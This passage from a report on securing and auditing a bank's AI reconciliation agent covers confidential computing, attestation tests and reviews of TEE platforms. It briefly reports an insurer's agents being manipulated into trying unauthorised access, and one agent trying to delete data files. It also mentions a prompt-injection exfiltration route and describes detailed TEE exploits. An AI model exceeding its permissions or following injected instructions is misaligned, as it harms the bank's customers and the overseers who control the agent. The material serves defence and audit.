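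The table sets the main protections for the reconciliation agent against these texts.

| Protection | EU law | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory | Required where necessary, with alternatives if encryption is not possible | The British statement expects controls for data in memory |
| A separate environment for scripts | One possible alternative to encrypting data in use | The FSB draft suggests isolating the most valuable systems |
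| The agent's own identity and narrow permissions | Least privilege, and limits on shared accounts | OSFI and the FSB draft apply both ideas to agents |
| Remote attestation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned by OSFI |
| Audit rights and an exit plan | Required for critical or important functions | The FSB draft recommends both for AI suppliers |

A bank can still use attestation as evidence that it complies with a broader duty. If its policy under Article 6 says that the agent's data stay in encrypted memory, stored attestation reports can help show the supervisor that the bank followed that policy. They are better evidence than a supplier's brochure, though the forgery problems described earlier still apply.

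### JPMorgan Chase's controls

JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response of 22 July 2026 to the FSB's consultation, describes in detail a framework that the bank is "building today" to support more advanced agents in future. The response shows what a large bank thinks it needs, but not that these controls have worked in production.

Much of it matches the design in the earlier sections. The bank wants to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software. It treats an agent as something that makes decisions under delegated authority, so besides checking the agent's identity, a system should check whom it is acting for and whether the action is allowed in the circumstances. For riskier agents, the bank would make that second check at the time of each action, because nobody can predict at design time everything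 an agent will try.

On containment, JPMorgan Chase's response says that a firm might restrict the environment in which an agent runs and limit its contact with outside systems and other agents, where a risk assessment justifies it. But it adds that this should not require "any specific technical control in all cases". A bank has an obvious interest in keeping that freedom, but the argument is sound, because an agent that summarises public news does not need the same barriers as one that can alter a ledger.

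The bank considers a person's approval important for irreversible actions but recognises that human review has practical limits, particularly where several agents work together. It therefore suggests checking the pattern of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping. In the reconciliation example, a clerk who approved 300 corrections in a row, each within four seconds, would deserve a closer look. The bank also wants a way to halt an agent or revoke its access, and it wants agents to stop safely when a system they depend on fails, instead of retrying and making the error worse.

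JPMorgan Chase disagreed with one idea in the FSB's June draft, which suggested adapting personnel controls so that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The bank would rather firms concentrate on attribution, accountability and oversight, with a named person responsible for each system. This seems the better approach. Controls designed for employees would fit an agent badly, because it can work at thousands of times a clerk's speed and exist in many copies, and a firm cannot discipline it.

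The bank also acknowledges in its response that many of these practices are immature and unevenly adopted. Some depend on information that only the supplier has, so the bank asks policymakers to set minimum controls and disclosure standards for suppliers. If the largest American bank cannot always get that information by negotiation, smaller banks will have more difficulty getting it.

### Mastercard and confidential computing

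Mastercard is the clearest public example of a financial firm linking confidential computing to agents. *Cloud engineering teams must protect AI agent data in use* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Krishna Mayuram, a vice president of cloud engineering at Mastercard, at a Kubernetes conference in November. Mayuram argued that the industry has protected data at rest and in motion and now has to protect data in use, and described doing so with confidential environments and confidential containers.

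Mastercard runs its platforms on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. Mayuram compared agents to microservices, the small programs that make up many large applications, because both have to scale up and down with demand. Mastercard also puts guardrails around agents at each step from development to deployment. As a payment network, it has particular reason to be careful, because every transaction carries customer data and it operates under many countries' laws.

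Anthony presents confidential computing as something Mastercard's teams use. Mayuram describes more generally what happens when "you" launch an application in a confidential environment, which doesn't establish how many of Mastercard's agents run this way or whether they handle live payments. Red Hat has added confidential containers to OpenShift, but OpenShift customers don't necessarily use them. The interview is therefore good evidence that a major payment network takes the approach seriously, but weaker evidence of how widely the network has deployed it.

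### How much public evidence there is

The FSB's final report includes a case study of an unnamed large life insurer. In tests before deployment, the insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems they had no permission to use. DIGIT reports that one agent tried to delete data files. These results support restricting agents from outside, since the insurer could not rely on the agents themselves to refuse.

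The faster payment checks that Microsoft reported at BNY show that an agent can save time in production, but not how well the agent is contained or whether its memory is encrypted.

Product announcements, such as Fortanix adding confidential containers to its platform or Cohere offering encrypted inference, are limited evidence of what banks have built. They show that banks can buy these products, but a bank that does may then spend a year on a pilot with synthetic data.

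There is little public evidence on how many agents run in protected environments, which data they handle, how often failed attestation stops real work, or how much overhead the protection adds at full load. Details of a bank's defences can help an attacker, so some firms may have working systems that they have not made public.

Supervisors are better placed than competitors to collect this information, because banks can answer them in confidence. The agencies could use their planned request for information to ask banks to separate live systems from pilots and to report failures as well as successes. Without this information, a bank planning a deployment has to rely on laboratory benchmarks, vendors' tests and its own pilots.

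## What an audit would have to verify

Firms publish so little about how these protections perform that each bank has to collect evidence from its own systems. It needs claims that a test could prove false. For example, a bank could claim that it releases the agent's disk key only to a confidential VM that runs an approved image with debug mode off. An auditor can test this by starting a VM with debug mode on and checking whether it can get the key. "Confidential computing protects the agent's data" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what result would contradict it.

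Forough and colleagues describe attestation evidence, freshness and provenance (the record of where data came from) as inputs to this kind of assurance. They found no established framework that combines the three for agents, so the bank's auditor has to put together a programme of tests.

### Design and operation

Auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately. The design is suitable if the control would meet its objective whenever people and software followed it. The control operated effectively if it met that objective throughout a stated period.

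Suppose the bank's verifier rejects outdated firmware when an auditor tests it on 30 September. If an engineer switched off the firmware check for a week in August, the September test would not reveal it. The auditor therefore also needs the history of changes to the verifier and a record of its decision on every session.

### Six claims and their tests

| Control | Claim | Evidence to demand | Test that should fail safely | Finding against it |
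|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Each payment case gets a new microVM, and nothing passes from one case to the next | Start and stop records, microVM settings, host patch dates | Leave a random marker in one session and search for it in the next | The marker turns up, or one microVM served two cases |
| Egress | Scripts have no network access, and the agent reaches only listed services | Proxy rules and their history, DNS logs | Try to send a marker to a server that the auditor controls | The marker arrives, or the attempt leaves no record |
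| Attestation | The verifier accepts only approved images on current firmware, with debug mode off | Verifier policy and code, stored reports, approved measurements | Submit reports that each have one fault | The verifier accepts a faulty report |
| Key release | AWS's key service, KMS, decrypts the identity key only for the approved signing program | The whole key policy, AWS's activity log | Request a test key from an altered enclave, then with the parent instance's role alone | KMS decrypts the key in either case |
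| Credentials | A token works for 15 minutes, for one workload and one ledger, and cannot approve a correction | Authorization server settings and logs | Use a test token after expiry, from another workload, and to approve a correction | The ledger accepts any of these requests |
| Logging | Every ledger query and proposal has an entry that nobody can alter | The agent's log, the ledger's own query log, storage permissions | Try to change a test entry as an administrator, then match the two logs | The change succeeds, or the agent's log lacks a query |

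The auditor should use dummy secrets and test accounts, so that a failed control exposes nothing valuable. Each faulty request should be paired with a valid one, because otherwise a verifier that rejects everything would pass every attestation test. Each faulty request should have only one fault, or the verifier may reject it for a reason the auditor was not testing.

### Faulty attestation reports

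| Fault | How the auditor can produce it |
|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | Change one byte of the image and start it |
| Old nonce | Save a valid report and submit it in answer to a later request |
| Debug mode on | Start the approved image with debugging allowed |
| Outdated firmware | Sign a report that lists an old version, for a test copy of the verifier that trusts the auditor's own root key |
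| False firmware version | Sign a report that lists the new version, and attach a certificate for the old one |
| Wrong connection | Relay a genuine report from a different VM |
| Unknown chip | Run the approved image on a machine rented from another provider |

One audit shows why the list has to be this detailed. Before Meta launched Private Processing, which runs a language model on WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review the service. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) reported in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that the WhatsApp app sent no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one confidential VM once could have copied its key and report and impersonated it from then on.

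The app checked firmware versions, but it read them from the attestation report, which compromised firmware can falsify, instead of from AMD's certificate. The simpler firmware test, which uses an accurate report from a machine with old firmware, would have missed this flaw because the app would have correctly rejected that report. Only a report with a false version would have exposed it.

The app also accepted any genuine AMD chip. Hess and colleagues point out that keys extracted from some AMD chips are freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. The verifier should check the chip's identifier in AMD's certificate, because someone with a stolen key can write any identifier into the attestation report.

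### Unmeasured inputs

The WhatsApp auditors found two ways to run hostile code in a VM whose measurement was correct. The host supplied a disk of settings, and a file on it could make Linux load an extra program library at start-up. The host could also supply false ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. A fake device in those tables could write to the VM's memory.

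An auditor should list every file, table and message that the operator can supply after the measurement, then alter each one and see whether the VM refuses it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) recommends such negative testing and says it could have caught many of the 28 issues found in that audit. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and uses a boot loader that checks the hardware tables.

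### Rebuilding the image

To test whether a build is reproducible, the auditor builds the image from the approved source on a separate machine and compares its hash with the one on the bank's list. If the hashes differ, the bank has to explain every difference between the two images, because one altered instruction can be a back door.

Hess and colleagues could not do this with WhatsApp's images. An engineer compiled the boot loader by hand, and others fetched the finished file from internal storage. In Hess and colleagues' attack scenario, someone replaces that file with a version that checks only the first 4 bytes of the next piece of software's 32-byte hash before loading it. Matching 4 bytes takes about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, or a little over an hour at a million attempts a second. The altered boot loader would pass ordinary tests, and its measurement would enter the public log during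 a routine update.

If a supplier cannot offer reproducible builds, the auditor can ask for an automatic build from recorded source and approval by two people from different teams. This makes secret changes harder, but the bank then relies on the supplier's build system.

### Leftovers, tokens and outgoing data

To look for leftovers, the auditor puts a random string in a temporary file, in a Python package folder and in the memory of a background process. The next session then searches for it. One clean pair of sessions proves little. If the platform wrongly reused a microVM in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n pairs would all look clean is:

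chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the platform reuses machines in 5% of cases, a test of 60 pairs would find no reuse about 4.6% of the time. The auditor should run the test at the platform's busiest hour, when the incentive to reuse machines is strongest.

For the credential test, the auditor copies a test token to a second VM that runs the same software but has a different key. If the ledger accepts the token from that VM, it is not checking the key. The expiry test should include one request just after the 15-minute limit and another several minutes later, because services often allow for small differences between clocks.

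To test egress, the auditor should try a web request, a DNS lookup and a direct connection to an IP address, then check whether anything reached the receiving server. A server that received nothing is stronger evidence than a "blocked" entry in the proxy's log. The auditor should also try to upload a dummy file to a second account at the bank's model provider, since the attack on Claude Cowork used that route.

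### An audit of the reconciliation agent

Suppose the bank's internal auditor examines the agent for the period from 1 July to 30 September 2026. The agent runs in an AMD confidential VM, its scripts run in microVMs, and its signing program runs in a Nitro Enclave. The figures and findings below are invented.

The auditor first sets the scope of the audit, which is to determine whether anyone could have used the agent to read ledger records or file corrections outside its permissions. The audit covers the VM, the microVMs, the egress proxy, the enclave, the authorization server, the ledger and the logs. It does not cover whether the model picks the right supplier, which needs a separate test of the model's answers, or the model provider's systems, which the auditor cannot access.

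The auditor next checks the inventory. The bank's register lists four agents, but staff may have forgotten to enter others, so the auditor compares it with the cloud bill and the identities on the authorization server. The auditor finds a fifth identity, which belongs to a pilot that ended in May and can still get a ledger token.

The agent handled 5,520 cases in 92 nights. A program can check all of them against simple rules, for example that every session has a valid attestation report and that every ledger query appears in the agent's log. A person has to judge whether a query suited its case, so the auditor reviews 60 sessions chosen at random. By the formula above, a fault in 5% of sessions would probably show up in that sample, but a fault in one session in a thousand would have a 94% chance of being missed. The auditor therefore also reviews every use of an emergency account and the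 sessions in which trouble is most likely, such as those after a software release or a failed attestation.

The check of all sessions finds that from 3 to 9 August, the verifier would accept firmware older than the bank's minimum version. An engineer had lowered the minimum so that the overnight run could continue on an older server, and nobody else had approved the change. The auditor checks the stored reports from those seven nights against the correct minimum and finds that the VM ran on outdated firmware on two nights, when it handled a total of 120 cases.

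One of the sampled sessions contains the correction to the £48,200 payment. The auditor traces it back from the ledger:

| Question | Record | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The ledger | A clerk did, at 08:41, through the clerk's own login, and only the country code changed |
| Who proposed it? | The ledger's query log | The agent's identity filed it at 02:17 |
| With what credential? | The authorization server's log | A token issued at 02:11 for the enclave's key, valid until 02:26, with permission to read and propose |
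| Which program signed the request? | AWS's activity log | KMS had released the identity key to an enclave with the measurement of release 14 |
| What source code is that? | The build record | The auditor rebuilds release 14 and gets the same hash |
| Where did the agent run? | The stored attestation report | The signature, nonce, measurement, firmware and debug flag all pass a second check |
| What code did the model write? | The script's hash and a stored copy | The hashes match, and the script gives the same result on the saved ledger rows |
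| What did the model read? | The remittance note and the model's replies | The note contains no hidden instruction |

The records have to share identifiers, such as a token or session number. Otherwise the auditor has eight records with similar timestamps and no proof that they belong together. The bank must also keep the nonces, the certificates and the list of measurements it approved at the time, or nobody can repeat the attestation check.

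In seven of the 60 sampled sessions, the log has the script's hash, but the bank deleted the script after 30 days, so the auditor can't tell what those seven scripts did.

The written conclusion could read:

> The controls on the reconciliation agent were suitably designed, except that one engineer could change the verifier's policy alone. From 1 July to 30 September 2026, we found no failure of script isolation, egress control or key release. The firmware check did not operate from 3 to 9 August, and 120 cases ran on outdated firmware. A retired pilot project could still obtain ledger tokens, although the ledger shows no use of them. We could not establish what the scripts did in 7 of 60 sampled sessions. We did not examine the accuracy of the model's proposals, the model provider's systems, the chip makers' firmware or the cloud provider's buildings.

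This wording gives the bank's managers specific things to fix. Saying the agent "is secure" would go beyond the evidence, particularly for the parts the auditor did not examine.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

The bank can ask for a SOC 2 report on the provider's side of the system. For this report, an independent accountant examines the provider's controls against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that a type 2 report gives an opinion on both the design of the controls and their operation over a period. It contains the provider's description of its system, a statement by its managers, and the accountant's opinion, tests and results. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date.

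SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial reporting. If an outside company hosted the reconciliation agent, the bank's financial auditors might want a SOC 1 report too, because the agent's corrections change the ledger.

A SOC 2 report can cover matters that attestation cannot, such as whether a provider checked visitors to its data centre and removed the access of staff who had left. But the accountant tests only the controls the provider has described, so if the description leaves out attestation, a clean opinion is no evidence about it. The report also would not normally show which firmware was under the bank's VM on a particular date.

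The provider can also leave a subcontractor's controls out of the examination, which accountants call the carve-out method. A start-up that sells confidential inference could carve out the company that houses its GPUs. The bank would then have no evidence about the building where an attacker could fit an interposer.

The bank's auditor should check the system's name, the dates, the criteria and any carve-outs in a SOC 2 report before reading the opinion. The tests and their results deserve as much attention, and the American accountants' institute, AICPA, gives examples of them in its *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023). The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* suggests that banks consider whether a SOC report's scope and results are relevant to the activity the third party performs. The bank also keeps the risk, because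 getting such a report "does not relieve the user entity of responsibility", according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### Google and Intel's review of TDX 1.5

Few banks could examine a chip maker's firmware themselves, so they depend on reviews by companies that can. In mid-2025, Google's engineers examined version 1.5 of the TDX module with Intel's help, using the source code and a machine for testing attacks. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* reports five vulnerabilities. Four could leak the module's own memory, and one let a hypervisor take over a confidential VM completely.

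The most serious flaw was in live migration, which moves a running VM to another server. A malicious hypervisor at the destination could exploit it as follows:

1. It starts to import the VM's settings, which include "debug off", and interrupts the import partway.
2. It calls the function that sets up a new VM, asks for debug mode and deliberately includes an invalid value elsewhere.
3. The module switches on debug mode, reaches the invalid value and returns an error, but does not undo the change.
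4. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module does not check the settings again, so the hypervisor can now read the VM's memory.

The VM could have passed attestation and received customer data before any of this happened. Google advised customers that, until Intel's fix was fully deployed, they should confirm from the attestation report that migration was disabled. The bank's auditor can also test this by starting a VM with migration allowed and seeing whether the verifier rejects it. A careless migration policy could still let a VM move from a server with the fix to one without it.

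Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Customers got the updates between September and December 2025. Intel planned to wait until after the public disclosure on 10 February 2026 to start the process that lets relying parties verify the update. An auditor reviewing late 2025 might therefore have had to take the provider's word that a server was up to date.

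The review had large exclusions. Intel did not provide the source code of MCHECK, which verifies the platform's configuration. The engineers did not examine the program that signs TDX's remote attestation reports, or the migration management software, which was not ready. They also left out attacks such as TDXRay that observe memory access patterns.

Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5 and found several vulnerabilities. Google then found five more, so others may remain. The review is better evidence that specific flaws are gone than that no flaws remain, and the bank can use it to set a minimum module version.

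### A formal model of AMD SEV

Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, used Rosette, a language for automated reasoning, to model AMD's design from its specification. They then checked every state the model can reach against properties such as confidentiality and integrity.

Their model starts with the first version of SEV and adds some features of SEV-ES and SEV-SNP, including register protection, page validation and the detection of old memory contents. It leaves out SEV-TIO, which protects traffic with attached devices. Das works at AMD, which helps in understanding the design but makes the work less independent.

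A proof about the model applies to a server only if the chip and firmware behave as they do in the model. A model in which every write to memory arrives could not reveal the Fabricked attack, which stopped some of those writes. This work supports only the design, whereas AWS's proof about the Nitro Isolation Engine concerns actual source code.

Weerasena and colleagues also list availability among the properties they check. An auditor should look up their definition before relying on it, because a hypervisor can always stop a confidential VM.

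### Published audits of confidential AI services

The WhatsApp audit is the most useful public example for a bank because it covered a whole AI service. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025. They had the source code and access to live machines, and they ran the service's images under modified hypervisors. They found no sign that Meta could see users' data during processing or kept it afterwards.

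They also reported eight high-severity problems. One was that the VMs switched on the GPU's confidential mode but never verified its attestation report, so a fake device could have posed as a protected GPU.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 findings, partly fixed four, and left eight of low or informational severity unfixed. Hess and colleagues list two of the high-severity findings, on chip identity and reproducible builds, as only partly resolved, although Trail of Bits writes in the introduction to its summary that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. A bank should read the detailed list of fixes as well as the summary.

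The consultants did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. They noted that the tokeniser might leak prompts through shared caches, but rated this as informational and did not test it. TDXRay has since recovered prompts on Intel machines by observing a tokeniser. An auditor who relies on an old review should therefore reconsider its minor findings.

Fixes made after an audit can also become outdated. Meta responded to the missing-nonce finding by adding a nonce to every report, but SC Media later reported that the relay weakness found by Sardar and colleagues affects the same service. Meta has also revised its design paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), twice since the audit, most recently in October 2026. The audit is therefore good evidence about the system as it was in early 2025, but less so about the current one.

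NCC Group (2025) reported 21 findings in a second review of the service. It noted that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies with "imperfect track records", and that full transparency would require Meta to open all the files and cover them with attestation.

The same firm reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI tasks from users' phones on Google's servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work, including 15 on the public report. The reviewers found a timing weakness that might identify users in certain conditions, ways to overload the service, and a gap in a cryptographic protocol. They concluded that the design protects users well against rogue employees, and that only a decision by Google as an organisation could expose users' data.

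The external audit of Google's service did not cover the AMD SEV-SNP platform on which the service depends. Google says in its brief that an external auditor has validated that the design meets strict privacy and security guidelines, which a reader could easily take to include the hardware.

Narrower reviews need the same care. NCC Group (2024) found no problems with how Google handles certain disk keys, but it checked only two stated properties. A review's method also affects what it can find. For its *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, NCC Group mainly tested the running system, which can reveal faults in the live configuration but may miss flaws that reading the source code would reveal.

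### What the bank cannot inspect

| Hidden from the bank | What it can rely on instead | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker's closed firmware | Signed version numbers and outside reviews | Undiscovered flaws, and code that reviewers never saw |
| Secrets inside the chip | The chip maker's certificate | Whether somebody has extracted the key |
| Physical custody of the server | A contract, a SOC 2 report and a list of approved chips | A dishonest employee, or a change since the last inspection |
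| The provider's hypervisor, on Nitro | Service terms, an outside review and a partial proof | Parts that the review and the proof did not cover |

A certificate proves that AMD or Intel made a chip, but not that the chip's key is still secret, and the bank has no way to check whether it is.

Physical custody is easier to check if the provider cooperates. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to lock its servers in enclosures with numbered, tamper-evident seals and have outsiders inspect them. They also advised Meta to issue each server a certificate that names its chip. The server would keep the certificate's key only in memory, so opening the enclosure would cut the power and erase the key. A public log of the certificates would show which chips Meta had approved. Meta has since published its approved host identities, which Hess and colleagues consider a partial fix. A bank could ask its own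 provider for a similar list.

They also advised against the kind of AMD signing key that several machines can share, because someone could extract it from a machine that never appeared in the log, and auditors would have no way to notice.

Contracts discourage misconduct and give the bank a claim after a loss, but they cannot recover copied customer records. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, lists AWS's service terms, a 2023 review by NCC Group, and 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof for the Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS launched the engine in 2026, so the 2023 review cannot cover it. An auditor should check that each piece of assurance applies to the version the bank uses.

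Continuous checks can quickly reveal old firmware, an unapproved image or a move to an unfamiliar chip, but not a forged report. Evidence from a separate source, such as a TPM certificate from the cloud provider, helps more against forgery than repeating the same check every minute.

Together, these substitutes are probably good enough for the reconciliation agent, which can read a limited number of rows and propose corrections for a clerk to approve. They would be a weak basis for trusting an agent that could release payments on its own. The American guidance advises banks to document what they could not find out about a supplier and to consider extra controls or a different supplier. For the reconciliation agent, the bank could record that it cannot inspect the chip's key and list the existing row limit on each token as one of the extra controls.
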